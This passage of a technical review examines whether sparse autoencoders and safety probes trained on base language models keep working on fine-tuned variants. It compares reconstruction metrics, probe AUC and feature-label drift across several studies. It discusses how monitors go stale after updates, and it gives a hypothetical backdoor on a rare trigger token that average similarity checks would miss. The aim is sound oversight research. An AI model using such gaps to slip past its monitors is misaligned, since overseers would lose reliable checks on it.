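*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) measured how much a model's SAE features can change even when cosine similarity is high. Chopra fine-tuned a separate copy of Gemma 3 1B on each of four tasks: logical inference (MultiNLI), mathematics problems (GSM8K), refusing harmful requests (WildJailbreak) and calling software tools. Three of the copies were trained on 2,000 examples and the tool-calling copy on 50. Chopra then ran the original model and each fine-tuned copy on held-out examples of the task, passed both sets of activations through the same frozen SAE, and compared the resulting feature strengths.

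| Task | Layer 7: activations | Layer 7: feature strengths | Layer 22: activations | Layer 22: feature strengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical inference | 0.996 | 0.874 | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| Mathematics | 0.996 | 0.894 | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.998 | 0.898 | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Tool calling | 0.999 | 0.949 | 0.976 | 0.873 |

The table gives cosines at the end of training, using the SAE with 262,144 features. Activation cosines never fell below 0.96, while the cosine between feature strengths fell as low as 0.557. (The paper's introduction gives 0.509 for the same task and layer.) If two lists each had 60 equally strong features, a cosine of 0.557 would mean that they shared about 33. Real feature strengths vary, so the same cosine could also come from features that stay active but change in strength.

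The activation cosine doesn't correctly rank the four models by how much their features changed. At layer 22, the tool-calling model's activations had moved slightly further than the refusal model's, but its feature strengths had changed much less. This comparison is rough, because each model was tested on examples of its own task and the tool-calling test had only 13. Within a single task, the activation cosine also levelled off while the features kept changing. Between the 400th and the 2,000th example of logical inference, the activation cosine fell from 0.971 to 0.960, while the cosine for feature strengths fell from 0.740 to 0.557.

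Chopra calls the starting point a base model, but it was the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 3 1B, used with the SAEs Google released for that version. The experiment therefore covers further tuning of a chat model, and the step from a pretrained model to a chat model might look different. The study also has no baseline for random shifts. If an arbitrary shift of 28% would change the features just as much, then the low cosines reflect how sensitive the SAE is and are weak evidence about what the model learned. In a dictionary this large, a small shift might replace one feature with another of nearly the same meaning, and the cosine would count that as a complete change.

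Chopra also concludes that safety training, unlike the other tasks, disrupts early layers most. This is based on counting the features that switched on or off in the refusal model, 30 at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22. But the method collected the top ten features for each unusual direction of change, and it found three such directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22, so each count is just ten times the number of directions. The refusal model changed more at layer 22 than at layer 7 by both cosines in the table, as the other three models did.

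### Probes that survived a rotation

An SAE has to reconstruct the whole activation, but a monitor may need to detect only one property of it. Tsatsos tested whether linear probes for harmful requests survive fine-tuning on four base models: Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B. Each had two fine-tuned successors, the developer's chat model and a reasoning model that DeepSeek made by training the base model on 800,000 samples curated with its R1 model. Tsatsos trained a probe on each base model and applied it unchanged to both successors.

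The prompts came from XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts that use the same alarming words. For example, one is about how to kill a person and another is about how to kill a Python process. To make the test harder, the probe was tested only on kinds of prompt missing from its training data.

Tsatsos defined a model's safety direction as its average activation on unsafe prompts minus its average on safe ones. This direction rotated by 17° to 35° between the base models and their successors, but the probes' performance barely dropped. Performance is measured by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen unsafe prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The probes had AUCs of 0.878 to 0.931 on their own base models, and these changed by −0.011 to +0.027 on the successors. On prompts from OR-Bench, a separate benchmark, the change was −0.015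 to +0.053.

How far the safety direction rotated didn't predict how much AUC changed. Distillation rotated the direction by 30° to 35°, and AUC changed by −0.011 to +0.010. In two of the chat models, the direction rotated by only 17°, and AUC changed by +0.006 and +0.027.

Part of the explanation is that a probe computes w·x + b, so movement perpendicular to its weight vector w doesn't change its output. AUC can also fall proportionally less than the separation between safe and unsafe prompts. Suppose the two sets of prompts form equally wide, round clouds, and fine-tuning rotates the line between their centres by an angle θ away from w. The separation measured by the old probe is then multiplied by cos θ. For the distilled Llama model, a probe trained on the model itself had an AUC of 0.930. A rotation of 35° would reduce the separation by 18%, but would reduce the AUC only to about 0.886.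 The transferred probe's AUC was slightly higher, at 0.897.

That example also shows that the headline figures slightly overstate how well the probes transfer. They compare each probe's performance on the successor with its performance on the base model, but the successors' prompts were slightly easier to separate. In all eight cases, the transferred probes scored between 0.006 and 0.033 lower than probes trained on the successors themselves, which is still a small loss.

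Tsatsos tested whether the safety direction had moved unusually far by building 38 control directions in the same way from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt begins with "How" or is longer than the median. Distillation rotated these by similar amounts, and it rotated the prompt-length direction more than the safety direction in every model family. Distillation therefore seems to rotate directions in these models by roughly 30° in general, so a rotation of that size in a safety direction is not a sign that training targeted safety.

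The probes had clear limits even before they were moved to the distilled models. On XSTest they beat the best classifier using only the prompt's text by 0.15 to 0.20 AUC, but on OR-Bench the margin was as small as 0.03 for one model. At their default threshold, they flagged 29% to 42% of OR-Bench prompts that sound harmful but are benign. On the distilled models, they flagged 38% to 68% of these prompts, although their AUCs had barely changed. AUC depends only on how prompts rank, so it stays the same if every score rises by the same amount. SAEs could have the same problem, because features in ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs also have fixed thresholds. On a fine-tuned model, a feature's strength could rank texts as well as before even if the feature fired on far more of them.

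### Probes that went stale

Other monitors have done worse after much lighter training. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two instruction-tuned models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, then froze the probes and tested them after various updates to the models. Rank-16 LoRA fine-tuning cut a probe's AUC by at least 0.05 in 43% of cases. Quantization, which stores the same weights at lower precision, did so in about 2%.

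The results depended heavily on what the probe was for. Across all the updates, AUC fell by at least 0.05 in 57% of cases for probes that detect personal information, 36% for harmful requests, and 8% for a probe that Duan trained on XSTest. Tsatsos also used XSTest, so the good results in that study may be partly due to choosing a task on which updates affect probes less. The two studies also differ in their starting models, prompt formatting and the tokens their probes use, and any of these could contribute.

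In most of Duan's cases, fine-tuning had moved the relevant direction without erasing the distinction, since new probes trained on the updated models typically recovered 98% of the lost AUC. Longer training can move the direction much further. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports that probes fell to near chance within 1,500 steps of continued training, and that undoing a rotation corrected only about half of the drift.

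### Reinforcement learning and distillation

The type of training is another rough guide to how far a model has moved. In a preliminary run, Tsatsos also tested models that other researchers had trained from the same four base models using only reinforcement learning. Their activations had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 with the base model's, a shift of 2% or less, and the base probe's AUC changed by at most 0.002. For the distilled models, the cosines ranged from 0.96 down to 0.79, which correspond to shifts of 28% to 65%. Tsatsos left the reinforcement learning models out of the main study because they had changed too little to test whether a probe survives change, and warns against using them to draw conclusions about reinforcement learning in general.

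*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) also found consistently smaller rotations after reinforcement learning than after supervised fine-tuning. Shenfeld and colleagues compared models that had reached similar accuracy on a new task. Similarity to the starting model, where 1 means no change, was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after supervised fine-tuning. They argue that reinforcement learning changes the model less because it trains on the model's own answers, which the model was already likely to produce, while supervised fine-tuning pulls the model towards text from other sources.

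That similarity score can be high even when an SAE no longer works, because it compares which texts lie close together in each model. Rotating the whole activation space would leave the score at 1 but make an SAE useless. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) describes each text by its angles to a shared set of example texts, which such a rotation also leaves unchanged. Probes built on those angles kept, on average, at least 85% of their above-chance performance when moved between independently trained models. Some of those models have activations of different widths, so an SAE trained on one could not take the other's activations as input.

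Small shifts from reinforcement learning can still change which features are active. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) used a single SAE to follow a small Qwen chat model through this kind of training. Reconstruction error hardly changed, but the overlap between the active features and the original ones fell from 1 to 0.716. An SAE trained on the base model might behave differently, because theirs was trained on activations from every stage of training and left about half of the variance unexplained throughout.

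### Using the checks for triage

The checks that need little compute are most useful at the extremes. A cosine similarity of 0.9998, measured at the SAE's layer on the relevant kind of text, means that the SAE receives nearly the same input as before fine-tuning. A cosine of 0.67 is a good reason to expect the SAE to fail. Most of the supervised variants here fall between about 0.8 and 0.98, where the cosine is a poor predictor of whether the SAE still works and the only way to find out is to run it.

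It may be possible to decide which monitors to test first without running the updated model. Duan trained a predictor on facts available beforehand, such as the type of update, the layer, and how well the base model's activations separated the two classes. The predictor ranked the likely failures better than averages from past cases did, even for new kinds of update. It had no clear advantage on a new model, although this was a hard test because the study included only two models. Duan recommends using the predictor to prioritise tests, not to certify that a monitor still works.

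An average over sample text can't certify that fine-tuning has left a model's activations nearly unchanged on every input. Suppose a backdoor makes the fine-tuned model's activations perpendicular to the base model's on one token in 10,000 and leaves them unchanged on the rest. The average cosine similarity would be 0.9999, as high as for the reinforcement learning models that had barely changed. Checking the lowest cosines would expose the backdoor, but only if the sample contained the trigger.

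## Testing whether a base SAE reconstructs the fine-tuned model

Running a base SAE on a fine-tuned variant requires no training, only some text and both models' weights. Researchers have published results for about a dozen variants. In most cases, the base SAE reconstructed the variant's activations somewhat worse than it reconstructed the base model's, or somewhat worse than an SAE trained on the variant did. In two cases, it failed completely. The apparent size of the usual loss depends heavily on the metric.

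### The metrics

Let x be an activation, x̂ the SAE's reconstruction of it, μ the average activation, and E an average over tokens. Then

L0 = E[number of nonzero entries in f(x)]

FVU = E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − μ‖²

explained variance = 1 − FVU

An SAE that always returns the average activation has an FVU of 1, so an FVU above 1 means the explained variance is negative. FVU means little without L0, because an SAE can usually lower its error by activating more features.

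The other two metrics come from splicing the SAE into the model. The model's loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. L_clean is the ordinary loss, L_SAE is the loss when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activation at one layer, and L_zero is the loss when zeros replace that activation.

added loss = L_SAE − L_clean

loss recovered = (L_zero − L_SAE) / (L_zero − L_clean)

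*Aligned Training* (2026) gives the same formulas for explained variance and loss recovered. Lieberum and colleagues use added loss as their main measure of quality and FVU as a secondary one.

He and colleagues and *DLM-Scope* define explained variance differently. They divide the error by the squared length of x, without first subtracting the average activation from x. Suppose the average activation accounts for 80% of the squared length. An SAE that explains 60% of the variance by the formula above then scores 92% by theirs (1 − 0.4 × 0.2), and one that always returns the average scores 80%. Their figures can be used to compare SAEs within a paper, but not across papers.

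### Why loss recovered looks so good

The usual evidence that base SAEs transfer is a 2024 study of chat models, which Kutsyk and colleagues set out to extend. In its main test, the researchers took an SAE trained on Mistral-7B and spliced it into layer 16 of the chat version, Mistral-7B Instruct. The chat model's loss on ordinary text was 1.70. It rose to 1.80 with the base SAE and to 10.37 with zeros, so the loss recovered was

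(10.37 − 1.80) / (10.37 − 1.70) = 8.57 / 8.67 = 98.85%

A native SAE raised the loss to 1.78 and recovered 99.01%. By this metric there is almost nothing to choose between the two SAEs.

The other metrics show a clearer gap. The base SAE explained 60.9% of the variance and the native SAE 69.2%, so the base SAE left about 27% more variance unexplained. It also used more features per token, 126 compared with 101. Using more features should have reduced its error, so either figure alone understates how much worse it was.

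Loss recovered hides this because its baseline, zeroing the activations, is so destructive. Mistral's layers have no bias terms, so a zero activation stays zero through to the output, and the model gives every token the same probability. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, that makes the loss ln 32,000, or 10.37, and almost any reconstruction does better. An SAE that added 0.87 to the loss would more than halve the typical probability of the correct next token, yet it would still recover 90% of the loss.

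Added loss, which doesn't depend on this baseline, was 0.10 for the base SAE and 0.08 for the native one. Another option is to estimate how much pretraining compute would produce a model that predicts as badly as the spliced one. According to *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), Gao and colleagues found that reconstruction errors can reduce performance as much as cutting a model's pretraining compute to 10%. The researchers who ran the Mistral test called the zero baseline very unrealistic and said that a fuller evaluation would use this kind of compute measure.

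### The first chat models

The 2024 study covered Mistral-7B, Qwen1.5 0.5B and Gemma v1 2B, each paired with its chat version. For each pair, the researchers trained one SAE on the base model and one on the chat model, at the same middle layer. They trained both on the Pile, a large collection of general text. They then ran both SAEs on both models, using 50,000 to 100,000 tokens of the Pile with no chat formatting.

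On Qwen, which SAE was better depended on the metric. The base SAE added less to the chat model's loss (0.24 against 0.43) than the native SAE, which was trained on the chat model itself. It also used fewer features (18 against 27), but it explained less of the variance (59.2% against 76.1%).

One possible reason is that chat training made Qwen worse at predicting ordinary text, raising its loss on the Pile from 2.29 to 2.99. If the base SAE discards some of what chat training added, it may push the activations back towards those of a model that predicts such text better. The low added loss would then be partly due to the SAE's failure to reconstruct those changes. The results on the chat model's own answers fit this explanation, since the base SAE added more loss there than the native one (0.69 against 0.58).

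The base SAE failed on Gemma v1 2B, whose weights had changed unusually much during chat training. It added 6.99 to the chat model's loss, compared with 0.06 for the native SAE, though it still recovered 25% of the loss. Its explained variance was −1,499%, which means its squared error was about 16 times the variance.

The researchers also applied SAEs trained on chat models to base models. With Mistral, this worked less well than applying the base SAE to the chat model. The chat SAE added 0.28 to the base model's loss and explained 52.6% of the variance, while the base model's own SAE added 0.12 and explained 68.1%. With Gemma, the chat SAE failed even more badly on the base model than the base SAE did on the chat model. Qwen was an exception. Its chat SAE explained 69.9% of the base model's variance, close to the 74.4% explained by the base model's own SAE, although it needed twice as many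 features. Three pairs are too few to say that one direction is generally easier.

Few people use a chat model to continue web pages, so the researchers also had Mistral Instruct answer about 50 instructions and tested both SAEs on the answers. The native SAE explained 54.4% of the variance, down from 69.2% on the Pile, and the base SAE explained 49.7%, down from 60.9%. The gap between them narrowed, but neither SAE had been trained on chats, so the native SAE was a weaker standard of comparison than on the Pile.

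### A few enormous activations

All these figures exclude the tokens, well under 1% of the total, whose activation vectors are many times longer than the rest. In Mistral Instruct, 53% of the excluded tokens were the marker that opens each text and 46% were newlines. In the Qwen chat model, all of them were within the first ten positions.

Including these tokens changes the results greatly. On the Qwen chat model, the base SAE's explained variance fell from 59.2% to −160%, its L0 rose from 18 to 46, and its added loss rose from 0.24 to 0.70. The native SAE's explained variance stayed at 76%. The base SAE's average squared error rose from 344 to 67,934. Since only about 0.17% of the tokens caused this increase, their squared error must have averaged around 40 million, more than 100,000 times that of ordinary tokens. On Mistral Instruct, including the tokens cut the base SAE's explained variance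 from 60.9% to 32.2%. Training each base SAE a little further on the chat model largely fixed the problem.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) links such outliers to attention sinks, tokens that attract a large share of the model's attention almost regardless of the text's content. Early layers write a few huge values at these positions, always in much the same direction. In the middle layers of the ten models Delisle and Tan tested, a single direction accounted for 70% to 99.9% of the variance.

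This can also make a poor reconstruction look excellent. An SAE reproduces the dominant direction almost perfectly, so nearly all its error lies elsewhere. If the dominant direction holds a share w of the variance, then

FVU outside that direction ≈ reported FVU / (1 − w)

In GPT-2, the dominant direction accounts for 97% of the total variance (w = 97%). An SAE that explains 99.6% of the total leaves about 14% of the variance outside that direction unexplained. If moving this SAE to a fine-tuned model doubled that to 28%, the reported explained variance would drop only from 99.6% to 99.2%, and most readers would conclude that the SAE had transferred. The worst case was Qwen-2.5-7B, where the SAEs explained 99.96% of the total but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained.

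The simplest precaution is to leave out the first token of each text, but it doesn't always work. Doing so reduced the dominant direction's share from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but the share stayed at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B. Measuring the FVU with the dominant direction removed, as Delisle and Tan do, is safer.

Most of the later transfer tests leave out start-of-text tokens. When training SAEs on a chat model, Lieberum and colleagues also skipped the formatting that opens the user's turn, partly because its activations are so large. Although these exclusions make sense for studying typical tokens, safety researchers often read activations at formatting tokens. For example, Galichin and colleagues looked for refusal features at the last token of the chat template, which for Gemma 2 is a newline. A good average over ordinary tokens doesn't tell us how well the SAE works on formatting tokens.

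### A mathematics model and a Python model

Kutsyk and colleagues studied fine-tuning on narrower subjects instead of chat. They used SAEs released by others, one for layer 8 of Mistral-7B and one for layer 6 of Gemma-2b. They ran each SAE on its base model and on the fine-tuned variant, using about 256,000 tokens of the SAE's training text. When measuring loss and explained variance, they filtered out the largest activations. They didn't train SAEs on the fine-tuned variants, so they could only measure how much worse each SAE did on the variant than on the base model.

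For MetaMath, the mathematics variant of Mistral, the added loss was almost the same as for the base model, 0.16 against 0.15. L0 rose from 83 to 90, and explained variance fell from 68% to 58%. As with Mistral's chat version, the SAE seemed nearly unaffected when measured by added loss, but the share of variance it left unexplained grew by about 30%.

For the Python variant of Gemma, the added loss rose from 0.51 to 4.21 and explained variance fell from 97% to −1,027%. If zeroing the activations gives a loss of 12.45, as it did for Gemma in the earlier study, this SAE still recovered about 54% of the loss, even though its squared error was 11 times the variance.

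The Python model also showed a warning sign that is easy to check without splicing anything. The share of dead SAE features, meaning those that never activated in the sample, fell from 48.1% on the base model to 0.1% on the Python model. The revived features were only weakly active, but when thousands of dead features start activating at once, the model is probably producing activations unlike those the SAE was trained on. For MetaMath, the share of dead features only fell from 0.76% to 0.64%.

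The Python variant started from Gemma's chat version, on which a base SAE had already failed, so this result doesn't show that training on Python ruins SAEs. Kutsyk and colleagues expected the extra round of training to make reconstruction worse, but −1,027% is no worse than the −1,499% that the earlier study found for the chat version alone. The two figures come from different SAEs, layers and text, so comparing them can't show whether the Python training did further damage. Running the same SAE on the chat version as well would have separated the effect of the Python training from that of the chat training.

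### Gemma 2 and the reweighting hypothesis

The base SAE's failure on Gemma v1 did not recur with Gemma 2. Lieberum and colleagues trained native SAEs at layers 9, 20 and 31 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, using the same pretraining documents as for the base SAEs but with each one wrapped in the chat template. They then had the chat model answer 1,024 prompts from the data Google used to fine-tune Gemini 1.0 Ultra, and compared the two kinds of SAE on the answers.

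The base SAEs added almost as little loss as the native ones. The two differed more in FVU, as they had for Mistral and Qwen. On the users' prompts, splicing in a base SAE sometimes reduced the chat model's loss. Lieberum and colleagues point out that chat training doesn't teach a model to predict what users write, so its predictions there may have room to improve. Added loss on prompts is therefore a poor measure of an SAE's quality.

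They also tested whether the chat model's activations had changed in overall size. Rescaling the activations to the same size as the base model's lowered L0 but made the tradeoff between sparsity and error very slightly worse, so a change in size doesn't seem to be the problem.

To explain why loss looks better than FVU, Lieberum and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning mostly "re-weights" features the base model already had, which a base SAE can still reconstruct, and adds some chat-specific features that have little effect on predicting the next token. A base SAE would miss the new features. FVU measures everything the SAE misses, in proportion to its squared length, whereas added loss measures only the effect on next-token prediction. If the new features made up 5% of the variance but barely affected predictions, missing them would raise the FVU by 5 percentage points and leave the loss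 almost unchanged.

They offer this as speculation, and other explanations fit the same numbers. For example, fine-tuning could have rotated some old features slightly, so that the SAE reconstructs them imperfectly but well enough for later layers to still work. Examining the error could help tell these explanations apart. If the error contains new features, it should be large on particular kinds of text and point in a few consistent directions.

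If the hypothesis is right, it is less reassuring for safety than it sounds, because a feature that determines whether the model helps with a dangerous request might matter too rarely to affect the average loss.

An SAE can also add little more loss to the fine-tuned model than to the base model and still reconstruct both poorly. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, spliced a Gemma Scope SAE into Gemma 2 2B and its chat version and measured the loss on 409,000 tokens of web text. The SAE added 0.863 to the base model's loss and 0.886 to the chat model's. They reasonably conclude that the SAE transfers, but it cut the typical probability of the correct next token by more than half in both models.

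### New text or a new model?

Most of the tests above change only the model, or change the model and the text together. Galichin and colleagues measured the effects of these two changes separately in six models (Gemma 2 2B and 9B, Llama 3 3B and 8B, and Qwen2.5 3B and 7B). They trained SAEs on each base model at about 35%, 55% and 75% of its depth. They kept L0 fixed, so any failure had to appear in the reconstruction error.

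Switching the base model's input from web text to chats raised the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) by about 5%, and switching to the chat model on the same chats added another 2% to 3%. These appear to be percentage points, since the plotted FVUs are all below about 0.35. So the change in text accounts for roughly two thirds of the total increase.

The base SAEs were about 9% worse than native SAEs trained on chats. Moving from the base model to the chat model made them only 2% to 3% worse, so most of the 9% gap probably comes from the native SAEs' more suitable training text.

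Other work confirms that an SAE's training text matters a lot, even when the model stays the same. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) compared SAEs trained on text from a single domain with the general-purpose Gemma Scope SAEs, on the same two Gemma 2 models. The specialised SAEs explained about 15% to 20% more of the variance at every level of sparsity. A general SAE applied to a medical or legal variant of Gemma could therefore show a large shortfall in explained variance that is unrelated to the variant's weights.

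The native SAE's training data also affects how good the base SAE looks by comparison. In the 2024 chat study and in Gemma Scope, the native SAEs were trained on pretraining documents, and the base SAEs came close to matching them. Li, Ye and colleagues (2025) argue in *Breaking the Block* that this kind of training suits chat models badly. The usual method joins unrelated texts into long blocks, as in pretraining. Their method uses the kind of data the chat model was fine-tuned on and processes it sequentially, without mixing unrelated contexts. This improved both reconstruction and interpretability. On the chat version of Llama 3.2 3B, 21.1% of the resulting features were high quality, compared with 7.0% and 10.2% for two standard methods. The native SAEs that the base SAEs nearly matched may therefore have been fairly poor themselves.

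The Qwen2.5 models were an exception in Galichin and colleagues' results, because their base SAEs hardly deteriorated in any setting. Galichin and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's base models having already seen a lot of conversation in pretraining. That is plausible, but massive activations could produce the same result. Delisle and Tan found that one direction held 99.7% of the variance in the middle of Qwen-2.5-7B, even without the first token. At that share, a 10-point rise in the FVU in all other directions would raise the total by only 0.03 points. Whether this happened depends on how many affected tokens the sample included, and measuring the FVU outside the dominant direction would settle it.

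### The last layers

Galichin and colleagues tested three depths in each model, but none in roughly the last quarter, where two other studies found problems.

He and colleagues had base SAEs in two sizes for each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B. They ran all 64 on the chat model, using 4,000 real conversations from WildChat, a public collection. Neither L0 nor added loss got noticeably worse except at the final layer, where SAEs of both sizes did worse. The figures quoted earlier, which show less added loss in the chat model than in the base model, come from layer 15. They had no native SAEs for comparison and did not explain the failure at the final layer.

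The exception at the deepest layer in *DLM-Scope* fits this pattern. Of the six layers it tested in Dream-7B's instruction-tuned version (1, 5, 10, 14, 23 and 27), only the last showed a clear gap in added loss between base and native SAEs, and the gap was much larger while the model was writing answers to instructions. The paper suggests that the base model's last layer lacks some directions that the tuned model needs in order to follow instructions. The study didn't test the layers between 23 and 27, so the failure could begin anywhere after layer 23. Results from He and colleagues suggest that it may be confined to the very end of the model, at least in Llama.

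We would expect the last layer to be the hardest for a base SAE, because the residual stream there contains the changes that fine-tuning made at every earlier layer. There is also no later layer to compensate for the SAE's errors, so they affect the model's choice of token almost directly.

*DLM-Scope* also found that splicing SAEs into the early layers of Dream-7B sometimes reduced the model's loss, even though the SAEs added no knowledge to the model. Added loss measures how a reconstruction error affects one task, and that effect may be small or even helpful when the error is large.

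Researchers don't always check the layer they use. In *When Safety Speaks a Language*, Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026) studied safety features in three chat models and eight languages. They trained their own SAEs for the Llama and Qwen models and reported the quality of those SAEs. For the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, they applied the base SAEs to all 42 layers, citing the 2024 studies as evidence that these transfer. But Lieberum and colleagues had compared base and native SAEs only at layers 9, 20 and 31, while Upadhyaya and Sikdar found Gemma's strongest safety signals for English at layers 38 and 40. The base SAEs may work well at those layers, but the earlier studies don't establish that, and measuring the reconstruction error would have been easy.

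### What good reconstruction leaves open

Even a base SAE that does well on every metric may not be using meaningful features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared fully trained SAEs with versions in which some weights stayed frozen at random values. Splicing either kind into the model had a similar effect on its loss, although the frozen versions had not properly learned features. Explained variance differed more, and in one comparison it was 0.81 for a fully trained SAE and at most 0.43 for versions with frozen decoders.

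Better reconstruction doesn't guarantee a more useful SAE either. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used SAE features to distinguish AI-generated text from human writing. SAEs for fine-tuned models had a much lower L0 and less reconstruction error than SAEs for base models, but the base-model SAEs were far better at detecting generated text. The two groups of SAEs were applied to different models, so the difference in detection may have come from the models' activations rather than from the SAEs.

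These results limit what we can infer from a good reconstruction score. A bad score is more informative, because if an SAE can't reconstruct the fine-tuned model's activations on ordinary tokens, there is little reason to trust its list of active features as a description of those activations.

### Reading the results

The table lists the base SAE's result on the variant first, then the comparison. The first five rows exclude the largest activations.

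| Variant and layer | Text | Compared with | Added loss | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B Instruct, 16 | The Pile | Native SAE | 0.10 vs 0.08 | 60.9% vs 69.2% |
| Qwen1.5 0.5B chat, 13 | The Pile | Native SAE | 0.24 vs 0.43 | 59.2% vs 76.1% |
| Gemma v1 2B chat, 9 | The Pile | Native SAE | 6.99 vs 0.06 | −1,499% vs 79.1% |
| MetaMath (Mistral-7B), 8 | SAE's training text | Same SAE on base model | 0.16 vs 0.15 | 58% vs 68% |
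| Gemma-2b Python, 6 | SAE's training text | Same SAE on base model | 4.21 vs 0.51 | −1,027% vs 97% |
| Gemma 2 9B chat; 9, 20, 31 | Model's answers | Native SAE | Nearly equal | Wider gap |
| Llama-3.1-8B Instruct, all 32 | Chats | Same SAE on base model | Similar or lower, except at the last layer | No comparison given |
| Six chat models, 35–75% depth | Chats | Native SAE | Not measured | About 9 points lower |
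| Dream-7B Instruct, six layers | Masked text and answers | Native SAE | Nearly equal, except at the last layer | Similar at most layers |

The first measure to check in results like these is explained variance on ordinary tokens. If it is negative, the SAE has failed, regardless of the loss recovered. If it is positive, the next step is to compare it with a native SAE's at a similar L0, on the kind of text the variant will handle and at the layer where the SAE will be used. Added loss is a useful second check, but a small value doesn't make up for a clear gap in explained variance. With a gap of 8 to 17 points, as in the Mistral and Qwen chat models, a base SAE misses part of what a native SAE would capture, but it preserves enough of the activation to be worth using to look for familiar features.

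## Testing whether features keep their meaning and their effects

A base SAE can reconstruct a variant's activations perfectly even when its feature labels are wrong. In the colour example, suppose the base model uses the direction (1, 0) for red things, and fine-tuning changes its use to warnings. The SAE still reconstructs (1, 0) exactly, so explained variance doesn't drop, but anyone who relies on the old label will mistake warnings for red things.

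Researchers studying fine-tuned models often assume that feature labels still apply. Chopra looked up existing descriptions, in a public database, of the features that fine-tuning had disturbed most, then had a language model sort the features into seven categories, such as code, reasoning and safety. The descriptions did not account for the fine-tuning, so a feature that now responded to something else would still have gone into its old category.

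### Does a feature fire on the same tokens?

The simplest check is to run the same text through both models and correlate each feature's strength in the two models, token by token. Kutsyk and colleagues did this for about 1,000 features per SAE, leaving out any that fired on more than 10% of tokens or on fewer than 0.001%. The average correlation was 0.958 for MetaMath and 0.39 for the Python version of Gemma, although about 10% of the Python model's features still scored above 0.8.

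The MetaMath figure is good evidence that most features fire on the same tokens in both models, at least on general text. It is weaker evidence that the features' labels still apply. Some of the agreement comes from both models reading the same words, and the test didn't include mathematics problems, where a mathematics model's features are most likely to have changed.

Correlation is also unaffected by uniform changes in scale. In the earlier example where fine-tuning turned the red direction by 30 degrees, every pure red token would lose the same share of its strength, so the correlation would be 1 despite the reconstruction error.

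Kutsyk and colleagues suggest that the 10% of features with high correlations in the Python model probably stayed interpretable if they were interpretable before. They add that the result could be noise, and they didn't read the passages that activated these features. Noise is a real possibility for the rarest features. A feature that fires on 0.001% of tokens fires only two or three times in a sample of 256,000, so a single strong activation shared by both models could produce a high correlation. Plotting the correlations against how often each feature fires would show whether this explains the result.

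If some of these features survived fine-tuning, a monitor that uses only those features might still be useful even though the SAE as a whole had failed.

### Why the output comparison misled

The comparison of output effects that Kutsyk and colleagues later corrected uses the feature's decoder direction, d, and the model's final weight matrix, W_U. The feature raises or lowers the scores of all possible next tokens in proportion to

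W_U · d

Between the base model and the variant, these scores had an average correlation of 0.9996 for MetaMath and 0.952 for the Python model.

These high figures mainly show that fine-tuning barely changed W_U, because d is the same for both models. The method came from Bricken and colleagues, who used it to compare features from separately trained SAEs. Agreement is informative in that case because each SAE has its own d.

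Combining the two measures doesn't fill the gap either, because a high correlation between activations shows only that the encoder still detects something similar. The variant may no longer represent the concept along the decoder direction, which ablation and steering use.

### Features that were dead before fine-tuning

Correlation is undefined for a feature that never fires in one of the models, so Kutsyk and colleagues used a different measure for dead features. They added 10⁻¹⁰ to every strength, took base-10 logarithms, and averaged the absolute difference between the two models. For features that were dead in the base model but not in the variant, the average was 0.025 for the Python model and 0.0003 for MetaMath. They inferred from these small values that the revived features were only very weakly active.

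This measure depends much more on how often a feature fires than on how strongly. A token on which the feature has strength 1 in one model and 0 in the other contributes 10 to the average, and a strength of 0.1 still contributes 9. A score of 0.025 therefore means that the feature fired on roughly 0.25% of tokens. The MetaMath score corresponds to about 8 tokens out of 256,000. However, a separate figure supports the claim that revived features are weak in the Python model, where the highest strength among 100 of them was only 1.1.

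Two features changed the other way, firing in the base Gemma but never in the Python model. Their scores were 0.34 and 3.19, so one of them was probably active on about 30% of tokens in the base model.

Revived features, which never fired on the base model but do fire on the variant, are better evidence about the SAE than about the variant. They have no established meaning to carry over. Kutsyk and colleagues explain that training tends to leave such features pointing away from all the activations the SAE has seen, so someone who wrote new labels for them might be describing errors in the SAE.

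### Testing the labels themselves

A more direct test checks whether a label written for one model predicts when the feature fires in another. *SharedSAE* (2026) ran a similar test with a single dictionary shared by several language models. Labels that scored well on one model mostly carried over to the others. The shared features also tended to play related roles across models, though the paper says this doesn't establish that they have equivalent causal effects. The result is encouraging for labels in general, but a dictionary designed for several models has an advantage over a base SAE, which wasn't trained on the variant.

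*Invariant Atoms* (2026) trained a classifier to sort texts into seven semantic types, using 256 sparse coordinates computed from a base model's activations. On Mistral, the classifier scored 0.849 on the base model and, without retraining, 0.852 on a fine-tuned variant and 0.859 on a distilled one. However, 256 ordinary principal components gave nearly the same scores (0.849, 0.852 and 0.855). So the information that separates these types survived fine-tuning and distillation, but we can't conclude that each sparse coordinate kept its meaning.

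High label scores can also be misleading. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) found that features can get high scores even when the SAE is trained on activations from an untrained GPT-2 with random weights. A good score on a variant is therefore weak evidence that the variant uses the feature.

A feature may score badly on a fine-tuned model for reasons unrelated to fine-tuning. Heindrich and colleagues tested features for recognising answerable questions on several datasets within the same Gemma 2 models. The features' performance ranged from near chance to better than linear probes, depending on the dataset. So a label that fails on medical questions in a medically fine-tuned model might have failed on those questions in the base model too.

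### Feature drift

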